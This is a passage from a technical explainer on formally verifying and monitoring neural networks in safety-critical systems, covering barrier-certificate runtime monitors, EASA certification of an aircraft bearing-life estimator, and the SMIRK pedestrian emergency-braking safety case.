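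| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck | 6 | 6 |
| PyRAT, CORA | 5 | 6 |
| ACT | 3 | 6 |
| SuperSimple, SobolBox, n2v | 0 | 6 |
| NNV | 1 | 4 |

Nine tools, including three that completed no proofs, found all six counterexamples. The invalid certificates were evidently easy to detect, so a developer can run a quick search for counterexamples before attempting a slower proof.

The tools' results differed more on the Lyapunov benchmark. It tests a controller for a simplified quadrotor drone, using a small ReLU network in place of the drone's equations of motion. Each of the 80 instances covers the states whose Lyapunov value lies between two randomly chosen limits. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither proved any instances. The 68 proofs do not show that the drone is stable, because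 the randomly chosen ranges may not cover the whole region and 12 of the 80 instances fail.

### What each extra dimension costs

The computation needed for a proof over a whole state space grows quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose an engineer checks the conditions on a grid and needs 100 points along each axis for the required precision. The grid has 10,000 points with two state variables, 100 million with four, and a trillion with six.

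Branch and bound can settle large regions at once instead of using a fixed grid, but its worst-case running time also grows exponentially. Yang and colleagues report that verifying a fairly small certificate for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours. They reduce the work by training the network so that neighbouring states tend to have the same activation pattern, which gives the verifier fewer linear pieces to examine. The competition results show how much the tools have improved. The rules limit each benchmark to six hours in total, so the time limits for the 12 cersyve instances could average at most 30 minutes.

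A single run of the system visits very little of this space. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, point out that a grid along one path needs only about 100 points in this example, whatever the number of state variables. Most of the work in a full proof therefore concerns states that a particular system will never enter. However, nobody knows the path more than a short time ahead.

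### Verifying only the states within reach

Henzinger and colleagues therefore verify the certificate during operation, over the states that the system could reach in the near future. They use the continuous-time form of a barrier certificate, in which positive values mark the safe region:

B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state
B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state
(rate of change of B at x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0

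Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Inside the region, B may fall, but the permitted rate shrinks as B approaches zero. On the boundary, B must not fall, so the system can't cross it. The condition on starting states also rules out a certificate whose safe region is empty.

At each step the monitor does the following:

1. It reads the current state and computes a set that contains every state the system could reach within the look-ahead time. This requires a model of the motion and limits on the controller's commands, but no access to the controller itself.
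2. If the set contains no unsafe state, the monitor has finished for this step.
3. If it does contain one, the system may still be unable to get there, because the set is deliberately too large. The monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe one for a point on the certificate's boundary.
4. It identifies the activation pattern of the certificate network at that point and checks the barrier conditions in the region of states that share this pattern, which takes only linear inequalities.
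5. It moves on to neighbouring regions, whose patterns differ in one neuron, and checks those that lie on the boundary and within reach.
6. If any check fails, it raises a warning and the system can switch to its fallback.

The look-ahead must allow for the time the check takes. If the fallback needs h seconds and the monitor reads the state every ε seconds, each check must cover h + 2ε seconds, because the result may take up to ε seconds to arrive and the system then relies on it for another ε seconds until the next result. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound if every check finishes within ε seconds.

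### A satellite approaching another

The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite that must stay within another satellite's line of sight while approaching it. The state has three position and three velocity variables, and the control interval is 0.1 seconds. The table compares full verification by SEEV, a tool specialised in such certificates, with the monitor's warnings in 323 runs.

| Certificate network | Full verification in advance | Warnings, 4 s ahead | Warnings, 20 s ahead |
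|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | proved in 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | proved in 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | refuted in 6 s | 5 | 181 |

For the eight-layer network, full verification gave no answer in two hours, while the monitor found violations, taking less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. Henzinger and colleagues suggest also using the monitor before deployment to find counterexamples for retraining.

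A run without a warning is much weaker evidence. The eight-layer and sixteen-layer certificates had the same number of passing runs at every look-ahead time, falling from 318 at 4 seconds to 142 at 20 seconds. The reachable set probably never touched an unsafe state in these runs, so the monitor never examined the certificate. A pass would then show that the satellite was safe during the look-ahead time, but not that the certificate was correct.

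A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the reachable set, which does not imply that the satellite was about to leave its safe zone. A longer look-ahead makes the reachable set larger and warnings more frequent.

The published running times are averages, but the soundness theorem requires every check to finish within 0.1 seconds. Checks take longest near the boundary of the safe region, where many linear regions lie within reach, which is also where a late result is most dangerous. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a system already close to the boundary may leave the safe region before the fallback takes effect.

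### Certificates for systems with random disturbances

Both methods so far need a model of the motion. The monitor in Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, needs none. It is designed for systems subject to random disturbances, where a certificate can only limit the probability of failure. Its conditions are:

B(x) ≥ 0 at every state
B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state
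the expected value of B after the next step is at most B(x)

Low values of B are now the safe ones. If the conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the starting state, because a quantity that does not rise on average can only rarely reach 1 from a low value.

One of Cao and colleagues' test systems has a single state variable, which is safe between −1 and 1:

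next x = (0.5 + 1.5r) · x · (1 − x²), with r drawn uniformly between −1 and 1

Their certificate is B(x) = x². The average of (0.5 + 1.5r)² is exactly 1, so the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². From x = 0.4, the probability of ever leaving the safe range is therefore at most 0.16. This bound is very loose, because the next state is never larger than 0.77 in either direction, so the system can't leave the safe range at all.

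A single observation cannot refute such a certificate. At x = 0.4, for example, B is expected to fall from 0.16 to 0.11, but it rises to 0.45 when r = 1. The monitor therefore has to test whether B rises too often, or by too much, to be explained by chance.

### Betting against the certificate

Cao and colleagues treat this as a series of bets. The monitor starts each run with one unit of imaginary money and bets that B will rise. Let δ be the change in B at a step and λ the stake, which the monitor must choose before it observes δ. Its money after t steps is

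M = (1 + λ₁δ₁) · (1 + λ₂δ₂) · … · (1 + λₜδₜ)

If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so the monitor's bets are at best fair. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of M ever reaching 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M has grown from 1 to 20.

The bound applies to the whole run, however often the monitor checks and whenever it stops. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate doesn't have this property, because repeating it at every step would raise the overall chance of a false alarm above 5%.

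The monitor chooses its stake λ from recent changes in B, betting more when B has been rising steadily and nothing when B has mostly been falling. λ never exceeds 1/B, so M cannot become negative. If λ were always 1/B, M would be the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B then fell from 0.2 to 0.05 and climbed to 0.5, M would end at 2.5, while a monitor that bet nothing during the fall could end with up to 10.

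Because of the stake limit, the monitor can also miss a steady climb to the edge of the safe set. On a run where B only rises, M can never exceed the final value of B divided by its starting value. If B climbs steadily from 0.2 to 1, its value at the edge of the safe set, M reaches at most 5. This is below the monitor's threshold of 20, so the monitor raises no alarm.

### Alarms without danger, and danger without alarms

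The results agreed with the theory when the certificate was valid. Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states of the one-variable system. With α = 5%, the adaptive monitor raised false alarms in at most 0.9% of the runs from any starting state, and the fixed rule in at most 4.8%.

To test certificates known to be invalid, they computed in advance, for each certificate, a state from which B is expected to rise. One system was an oscillator whose certificate became invalid when an extra disturbance began at step 100. The monitor used a threshold that started high and fell during the run. It raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, but the oscillator never left its safe set. In another system, 43% of runs became unsafe, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

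The most realistic test used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In a simulator, the robot had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. Cao and colleagues introduced faults, for example by rotating the robot's commands 180 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force. An alarm locked the arm. The table gives the results for 180 faulty runs, with α = 10%.

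| Alarm threshold during the run | Upper limit on false alarms | Runs that left the safe workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 46.1% |
| Starts low and rises | 27% | 10.6% |
| Constant | 10% | 22.2% |
| Starts high and falls | 10% | 36.1% |

The best protection came with the weakest guarantee against false alarms, although no alarm occurred in the runs without faults. In one run with the wine bottle, the monitor raised an alarm at step 154. Without the stop, the arm left the workspace at step 206. In other runs, the arm was outside the workspace after 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. The guarantee does not cover such misses because it limits only how often the monitor raises a false alarm when the certificate is valid.

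The limit on false alarms also applies to each run separately. An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in 100 runs could set α to 0.05% for each, but M would then have to reach 2,000 instead of 20, and the monitor would miss more.

### The three methods on the same terms

| | Proof in advance | Look-ahead monitor | Statistical monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the motion | exact model, piecewise linear in Yang and colleagues' method | model, plus limits on the commands | none |
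| Guarantee | every run that starts in the region stays safe | the certificate holds on this run for the look-ahead time | limited chance of a false alarm |
| Cost in the examples | seconds to hours for each version | under 16 ms per step on average | 0.43 ms per step |

All three assume that the state is known. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) describes a way to relax this assumption. As the system runs, an estimator uses measurements and a model of the system to compute lower and upper limits for each state variable. A monitor could then check the certificate for all states between these limits.

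The balancing robot shows what can happen when the model is wrong. Suppose it picks up a load that makes its tilt grow by 80% per step instead of 50%. The motor can still reduce the tilt by only 0.3 per step, so the robot can no longer recover from any tilt above 0.375. The old certificate, |x| − 0.5, still classifies a tilt of 0.45 as safe, but from there the robot tilts to 0.51, 0.62, 0.81 and 1.16, and falls.

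The proof remains valid for the robot without the load and gives no warning. The look-ahead monitor uses the old model, so it predicts that the tilt will fall to 0.375. At best, it detects from the next reading, 0.51, that the robot has left the certified region. By then, no fallback that relies on the same motor can save the robot. The statistical monitor doesn't depend on the old model, but four steps of steadily rising tilt are too few to trigger an alarm, since the tilt does not triple.

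A violation found before deployment requires only retraining. If it is found in operation, the system needs a fallback that still works outside the certified region, such as locking a robot arm's joints. If no such fallback exists, developers can leave a margin by certifying a smaller region or by proving the conditions for a range of possible motions.

A late alarm can still help later runs. In the test system where 43% of runs became unsafe, Cao and colleagues retrained the controller and the certificate on recorded runs, and the share fell to 0.04%. The monitor raised no alarms after the retraining, so it gave no warning of the few runs that still became unsafe.

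## Predicting component life in aircraft: formal proofs as certification evidence

A company that wants to use a neural network in aviation must show an authority that training has not introduced unintended behaviour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied whether formal methods, the industry's name for symbolic verification and related mathematical techniques, could provide part of this evidence. They published their report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), in April 2023.

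Their example was a convolutional network that estimates the *remaining useful life* of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Such estimators typically receive measurements from several sensors at successive moments, sometimes with information about the flight phase or the environment. The estimate lets maintenance staff on the ground replace a part when it is worn instead of on a fixed date. An estimate that is too short wastes a good bearing, while one that is too long can leave a worn bearing in service.

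Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains why the usual evidence for aircraft software does not suit a neural network. Developers normally trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. But no single weight or neuron corresponds to a requirement, and tests reach full coverage of a network too easily to reveal unintended behaviour, as the experiments on neuron coverage also suggest. A proof that covers a whole set of inputs could provide some of the missing evidence.

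### Three constraints on one estimate

Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, express the estimator's requirements as mathematical properties that a verifier can check. Collins Aerospace had already entered three versions of the network, which differ in filter count and input size, in the 2022 verification competition. The benchmark has three kinds of constraint: robustness, monotonicity and if-then ranges.

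An invented estimator with two inputs is enough to show all three. Let e be an earlier vibration reading and v the latest one, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The estimated life in hours is

r = 100 − 80·ReLU(v − 0.2) − 50·ReLU(v − e)

The first neuron shortens the estimate when vibration is high, and the second shortens it further when vibration is rising.

*Robustness* requires that small measurement errors not change the estimate much. At e = 0.4 and v = 0.5, the estimate is 71 hours. Suppose each reading can be wrong by 5% of its value and the estimate may change by at most 5 hours. Both neurons stay active throughout this box of inputs, so the extreme estimates lie at its corners. They are 66.75 and 75.25 hours, both within 5 hours of 71, which proves the constraint. If the readings can be wrong by 10%, the input e = 0.36, v = 0.55 gives 62.5 hours, which refutes it.

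Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives the general form for networks that output numbers. Let X be the original input, Ω the box around it, and l and u the lowest and highest acceptable values of each output. The constraint holds if

max over Z in Ω of g(Z) ≤ 0, where g(Z) is the largest of fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ and lᵢ − fᵢ(Z) over all outputs i

A positive value of g means that some output is too high or too low.

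*Monotonicity* comes from the physics of wear. A worn bearing does not repair itself, so stronger signs of damage should never lengthen its estimated life. In the invented estimator, raising v never raises r, but raising e does, because a high earlier reading makes the trend look flatter. At v = 0.5, changing e from 0.4 to 0.44 lengthens the estimate from 71 to 73 hours. This would be a counterexample to the constraint "no higher reading may lengthen the estimate", although the network's behaviour is reasonable. A constraint on time series therefore has to specify whether it concerns one reading or a whole sequence.

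*If-then ranges* express what engineers already know about certain conditions. For example, if both readings are at least 0.8, the estimate must be at most 60 hours. The invented estimator never outputs more than 52 hours for such readings, so it satisfies the constraint.

A network can satisfy these constraints and still give inaccurate estimates. One that always outputs 50 hours would satisfy all three examples. Robustness and monotonicity only limit how the estimate changes, whereas an if-then range limits its value based on an expected life. A second range, such as "at least 80 hours if both readings are below 0.2", would rule out the constant network.

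### From an open problem to a routine one

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the study, reports that the demonstrations gave concrete evidence that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA and Collins Aerospace also used statistical techniques, for instance to assess the quality of the data. According to the summary, the tools needed further development, especially for networks with many inputs.

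Verification tools can now handle this estimator's benchmark. In the 2026 competition, seven of them decided all 62 instances, finding that the property holds in 45 and fails in 17. The competition's six-hour limit per benchmark allowed an average of less than six minutes per instance.

The 17 failures may not all be defects. Ladner and colleagues describe robustness instances that change between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%, around points drawn at random from the test data. If a sensor is accurate to 2%, a failure at 40% provides little evidence about the estimator in use. Developers have to derive the size of the change from the sensor's specification or from recorded faults before they can use such a result as evidence for or against approval.

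### Proofs around test points

In the benchmark, robustness and monotonicity are both *local* properties, so each instance covers only inputs near one recorded input. But the requirement is global, since the estimator should tolerate measurement errors at every input in its operating domain. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2024) addresses this gap by checking a representative set of local properties at the points of the test dataset. It combines abstract interpretation, which proves properties by bounding the output, with a search for counterexamples by simulation.

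Kirov and colleagues leave open how well the local proofs represent the global requirement, deferring both the empirical evidence and the mathematical bounds to future work. A benchmark instance that changes 16 inputs holds all the others at their recorded values, so it covers only a thin slice of the space around the recorded point, and no number of slices fills that space. The practical defence is that real sensor readings don't fill it either, because vibration, temperature and load vary together. The test data may therefore lie close to most combinations that occur, but this has to be checked by examining the data, since the verifier can't establish it.

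Local monotonicity is also weaker than its name suggests, because it compares each estimate only with the one at the starting point. The benchmark shifts the readings by 5% to 20% from a given point. Suppose the estimate at that point is 71 hours, falls to 60 when vibration is 10% higher, and rises to 68 when it is 20% higher. No estimate exceeds 71, so the comparison finds no violation, even though the network predicts eight more hours of life for a bearing that vibrates more than another.

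To catch this, the verifier has to compare every pair of inputs in the range, which takes two copies of the network in one query and doubles the number of neurons to analyse. The competition's first specification language could not express such comparisons, but Ladner and colleagues report that the version introduced in 2026 can.

Another approach is to choose a model whose structure makes the global constraints easier to prove. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes a jet engine life estimator built from explicit rules. Under stated conditions, its design keeps the estimate between zero and a fixed maximum and makes it monotonic. The developers ran no solver and call these properties candidates for proof. They also argue that such proofs are impossible for an unconstrained network with a million parameters. This claim is too pessimistic for local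 properties, which verifiers have proved for far larger networks, but it is more plausible for constraints over the whole operating domain.

### Where a proof fits in the approval process

Engineers often draw the development of aircraft systems as a V, with requirements and design descending on the left and tests ascending on the right. EASA's *learning assurance* adapts this process to trained components. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, draws the adapted process as a W that overlaps the ordinary V and the safety assessment. Developers verify the network twice, first as a trained model and then as the implementation that will run on the real hardware.

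In the table, the stages up to implementation follow Cofer's 2023 outline of the planned industry standard, and the last stage follows EASA's questions. The right-hand column applies each stage to the bearing estimator.

| Stage | What the developers have to show | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | what the network is for and its operating domain | permitted range of each sensor reading, and the three constraints |
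| Data | the data are complete and represent the operating domain | statistical analysis of the recorded bearings |
| Training | the network reaches its performance target | accuracy on bearings not used in training |
| Trained model | no unintended behaviour | proofs, counterexample searches and dense tests |
| Implemented model | it keeps the trained model's properties and suits the hardware | conventional software checks, and tests on the target hardware |
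| Operation | performance has not degraded and the data have not drifted | monitoring of inputs and results |

Cofer divides the search for unintended behaviour in the trained model into three parts. *Generalisation* concerns new inputs that lie between the training points, *stability* concerns small changes around those points, and *robustness* concerns inputs near the edge of the operating domain. The benchmark uses "robustness" to mean what Cofer calls stability. Neither is related to the stability proved with a Lyapunov function.

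For a simple network, Cofer would accept formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense training and test data as grounds for ruling out unintended behaviour. A proof can therefore replace many of the tests for such behaviour. It cannot replace data analysis or accuracy tests, because a network can satisfy every written constraint and still predict badly. It also cannot replace checks on the implementation, because a proof about the trained model may not hold after rounding, conversion to another format or a programming error.

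A verifier can also expose behaviour that ordinary development missed. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision avoidance network using Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

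How much of this evidence a project needs depends on the consequences of failure. Cofer proposes starting with two kinds of network:

- If a failure would have only minor effects, developers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements, with some additional information about the data and the operating domain.
- If a failure could be much more serious, they would need the full process. The network would also have to be simple, with a small number of well-defined sensor readings rather than images as input.

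Networks that interpret camera images would not yet qualify for the second route. The bearing estimator is easier to approve because people on the ground act on its output and usually have time to check it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies a similar principle to AI-based tools. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Without that check, a tool whose output affects safety needs qualification, which must be stricter when the risk is higher. The estimator would therefore need more evidence if mechanics stopped inspecting the bearings it classified as healthy.

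### Monitoring an estimate before the truth is known

EASA also asks how an operator will detect performance degradation, data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. For the bearing estimator, monitors can detect some of these problems at different times.

A monitor can check the inputs immediately. If the developers proved the constraints for vibration readings between 0 and 1, a reading of 1.2 lies outside the proof, and the estimate should not count. Such range checks are simple but miss unusual combinations of readings that are each in range. Cofer's list of techniques therefore also includes methods that detect inputs unlike the training data. As with the activation monitors, a warning does not mean the estimate is wrong.

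A monitor can also compare successive estimates. Suppose the estimator outputs 71 hours and then, after ten more hours of operation without a repair, 90 hours. The true remaining life has fallen by ten hours while the estimate has risen by 19, so the errors of the two estimates differ by 29 hours. At least one estimate must therefore be wrong by 14.5 hours or more. The monitor can establish this without the true remaining life, but it can't identify which estimate is that far off. It also can't detect an error if both estimates are wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

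Measuring accuracy in service takes much longer, because nobody knows a bearing's true remaining life until it fails, and the estimator is meant to have it replaced before then. If the network wrongly gives a healthy bearing 20 hours and mechanics replace it, they never learn how long it would have lasted. Inspecting the removed bearing shows how worn it is, which is useful but less exact. Overestimates are more likely to be discovered, through a failure or a badly worn bearing, but by then the monitor has failed to prevent the damage. Evidence gathered before deployment therefore matters more here than for a network whose errors become visible within seconds.

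The fallback, however, is unusually good. If a monitor rejects an estimate, the operator can return to the fixed replacement interval and usually doesn't have to decide within seconds. In flight, a system needs automatic switching like that used for the taxiing aircraft. ASTM F3269 is the standard for this and covers *run-time assurance*. Cofer includes an architecture based on its 2017 edition among the techniques for trustworthy machine learning. In a collision avoidance demonstration, the run-time assurance software assessed the predicted flight paths of a network planner and a backup planner and selected one. The test cases included an intentionally defective network.

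In an application for approval, a proof supports the claim that the trained network has a stated property within its operating domain. Run-time assurance supports the claim that the aircraft stays safe even if the network lacks that property, provided the monitor and the fallback work.

### Rules still in preparation

No finished European rule yet specifies how much of such evidence an applicant needs. The most developed guidance is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It covers networks that assist people and networks that cooperate with them under human oversight. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive or detailed guidance. Until formal rules exist, the agency can apply the objectives to an individual project, for example through a Certification Review Item.

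On 10 November 2025, EASA took the first formal step with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the section of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems. EASA intends the specifications to support AI first in the aviation domains named in the Act and potentially in others later. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build this general framework into each domain's regulations. The list of recent work EASA presented in September 2026 included the first proposal but not the second.

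That list also included Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August and calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, comes from a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. Cofer presented its outline in 2023 under the earlier designation AS6983, and the 2024 concept paper described it as still in progress. EASA expects to use such standards to supply the *means of compliance*, the accepted ways to meet an objective. Its research project on machine learning approval looked for other means of compliance, concentrating on representative data, generalisation and robustness.

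Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets objectives for concepts such as the operating domain, but that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for achieving them. An applicant who submits a proof must therefore also argue that the verifier is trustworthy. Given the false results recorded in the 2026 competition, an authority would have good reason to ask for a second verifier or for a proof that an independent program can check.

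Approval also has limited benefit for component life. An analysis within MSG-3, the industry's method for planning maintenance, can give an airline *maintenance credit*, which lets it replace some scheduled work with health monitoring. According to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, this credit covers only tasks that do not affect safety, and in November 2026 the rules for assuring the analytical software were still being written. For now, proofs about a bearing estimator are preparation for more critical uses, such as the in-flight advice to pilots that Collins Aerospace mentions as a possibility.

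### What retraining does to a proof

Operators will want to retrain an estimator as they collect data from more bearings. A proof applies to one set of weights, so it does not cover the retrained network unless someone shows how the two networks are related.

Suppose that retraining adds a small term to the invented estimator:

new r = old r + ReLU(v − 0.1) − ReLU(v − 0.2)

The term is zero up to v = 0.1, rises to 0.1 at v = 0.2 and then stays there. No estimate changes by more than 0.1 hours, and the consequences differ for the three constraints:

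- The if-then range survives. The old maximum was 52 hours, so the new one is at most 52.1, well below the limit of 60.
- Robustness at the tested point survives. The old estimate changed by at most 4.25 hours, so the new one changes by at most 4.35, and the limit is 5.
- Monotonicity fails. With e = 0.3, raising v from 0.1 to 0.2 used to leave the estimate at 100 hours and now raises it to 100.1.

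A rise of 0.1 hours is harmless, but it violates the constraint as written. A proof with a margin can still hold after a small change to the network, but monotonicity has no margin where the estimate is flat. A local check at v = 0.1 would find the violation, while one at v = 0.5 would not.

To reuse the old proofs in this way, the developers need a proven limit on the difference between the two networks over the whole relevant range. Comparing them on test data is not enough. A verifier can compute such a limit if it receives both networks in one query, which the competition's new specification language allows. But computing the limit is another verification problem, with twice as many neurons, so it is worthwhile only if it replaces many proofs.

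It is often simpler to repeat the proofs. If the limits on a robustness property depend on the network's own estimate at the test point, the developers must first recalculate them. The remaining work depends on what has changed:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Requirements and operating domain | keep, unless the new data extend the domain |
| Data analysis | repeat for the new data and for the combined set |
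| Accuracy tests and proofs | repeat for the new weights |
| Implementation and hardware tests | repeat where the new weights can affect the result |
| Range checks and comparison of successive estimates | keep, if the requirements are unchanged |
| Activation monitor | rebuild from the new network |

EASA's 2026 paper lists change management and configuration control among the things an authority should examine, but it does not specify how much evidence a developer must renew after retraining. For the bearing estimator, a capable verifier can repeat all 62 checks overnight on one rented machine, because the competition benchmark has a six-hour limit. Collecting new bearing histories and showing that they represent the fleet will probably take much longer.

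## Pedestrian emergency braking: a monitor inside a safety case

A proof or a test result supports only part of the claim that a system is safe. Engineers combine such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. An assessor can trace the argument from its top claim down to each piece of evidence and judge whether that evidence is strong enough.

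Complete safety cases for learned components are seldom public. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published one for SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake for pedestrians that Swedish companies and research institutes built together. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. It works as follows:

1. The radar detects an object. If the car would hit it in less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image on.
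2. The detector, a YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million parameters, looks for a pedestrian and draws a box around any it finds.
3. A second network, the monitor, checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images.
4. A few fixed rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If nothing has rejected the detection, the car brakes at full power.

The developers kept the operating domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed.

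### From a hazard to a number

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York that divides the work on a learned component into six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument that links its claims to the evidence. Developers repeat stages when a later result exposes a problem.

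SMIRK's hazard analysis identified two dangers. The system could miss a pedestrian, which can easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the developers call *ghost braking*. They rated ghost braking slightly less severe but much harder to control, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. The table covers ghost braking at each of the six stages.

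| AMLAS stage | What the developers do | Ghost braking in SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | assign system requirements to the learned component | brake only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| 2. Requirements | make them measurable and have experts review them | false positives on at most 0.1% of images within 80 m |
| 3. Data | collect separate data for development, internal tests and verification | cylinders for development, spheres and cones for internal tests, cubes and pyramids for verification |
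| 4. Learning | train the model and test it internally | 0.42% without the monitor, 0.012% with it |
| 5. Verification | test the model independently on unseen data, or prove properties of it | 0.21% without the monitor, 0.015% with it |
| 6. Deployment | test the whole system and monitor it in operation | no braking in 13 scenarios with simple shapes; the monitor stays active |

The 80-metre limit fits the four-second rule, since a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in four seconds. The percentages have a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took the required detection rate of 93% from an example in AMLAS and adapted the error limits from earlier research. They checked that SMIRK could meet these numbers, but did not derive them from an acceptable accident rate. Hawkins and colleagues consider it important for system requirements to state the acceptable risk. A per-image limit does not show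 how often a car would brake needlessly in a year of driving.

### The monitor's effect on the results

The simulator supplied eight human figures, and the developers never used the same figure in two data sets. They trained both networks on a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in a business suit. They reserved a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for verification. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model ran the verification on 208,884 images.

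| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first three rows give shares of all images in the range, including those without a pedestrian. The detector and monitor together accepted about 98% of the images that showed a pedestrian within 80 metres.

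The detector alone exceeds the limit on false positives, so SMIRK can't meet its requirements without the monitor. But the monitor makes the result in the last row worse. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, while Borg and colleagues judged the results against a limit of 3%. The combined system meets the 3% limit but would fail the written requirement.

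The 0.21% figure also makes the detector look better than it is. The results for separate groups of images imply that only 708 of the 158,066 images within 80 metres showed a cube or a pyramid, and that these 708 produced 306 of the 330 false positives. The detector therefore mistook the shape for a person in about 43% of these 708 images. Because the overall rate also counts the many pedestrian images, a detector could mistake almost a fifth of the shapes for people and still meet the 0.1% limit.

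With the monitor active, none of the shapes passed. The remaining 23 false positives were pedestrians. The testers counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the drawn box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. A distant child in a badly drawn box therefore counts as a false positive, even though braking would be right.

### What the monitor rejects

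The monitor is an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the developers use the mean squared error between the original and the copy as a measure of unfamiliarity. If the error exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the detection, and SMIRK leaves the driver in control. Like the activation monitors described earlier, it needs no written specification of a pedestrian, but it can reject the detection of a real pedestrian who looks unfamiliar.

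The monitor seemed to do little harm in the internal tests, where it raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 173 to 193. In the independent verification, it raised the number from 165 to 2,927. One pedestrian figure, the construction worker, accounts for about 92% of the additional misses. The monitor rejected 3.8% of the detector's correct detections of the construction worker, but only 0.02% of those of the businesswoman. The obvious explanation is that nobody in the training images was dressed like a construction worker. The published log of known errors covers children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the construction worker.

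The effect on braking could be larger than 3.8%, because once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show. One wrong rejection at the start could therefore prevent braking altogether.

The results were also poor in some other conditions:

- *At the edge of the image.* When a pedestrian was entering or leaving the camera's view, the detector missed 16% of images, and the detector and monitor together missed 22%. The overall limit of 7% hides this because such images are rare.
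- *Far away.* Beyond 80 metres, the combined system missed about a quarter of the images of the child. This distance lies outside the requirements.
- *Very close.* Within 10 metres, the autoencoder could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person, so the developers switched it off at that range. Only the detector and the fixed rules then protect against ghost braking.

The developers first gave the monitor the whole image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But the background then affected the monitor's output more than the object did, and the monitor could not reject simple shapes. The final version uses only the contents of the detector's bounding box, so it is much less suited to detecting that the car has left its operating domain.

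### Two collisions that count as passes

To test the whole system, the developers varied the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, distance, speed and direction, and the speed of the car, which gave 2,430 combinations. They chose 25 that include every pair of values at least once, such as "child" with "far away". In the same way, they reduced 324 combinations for simple shapes to 13. They then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in each numerical value.

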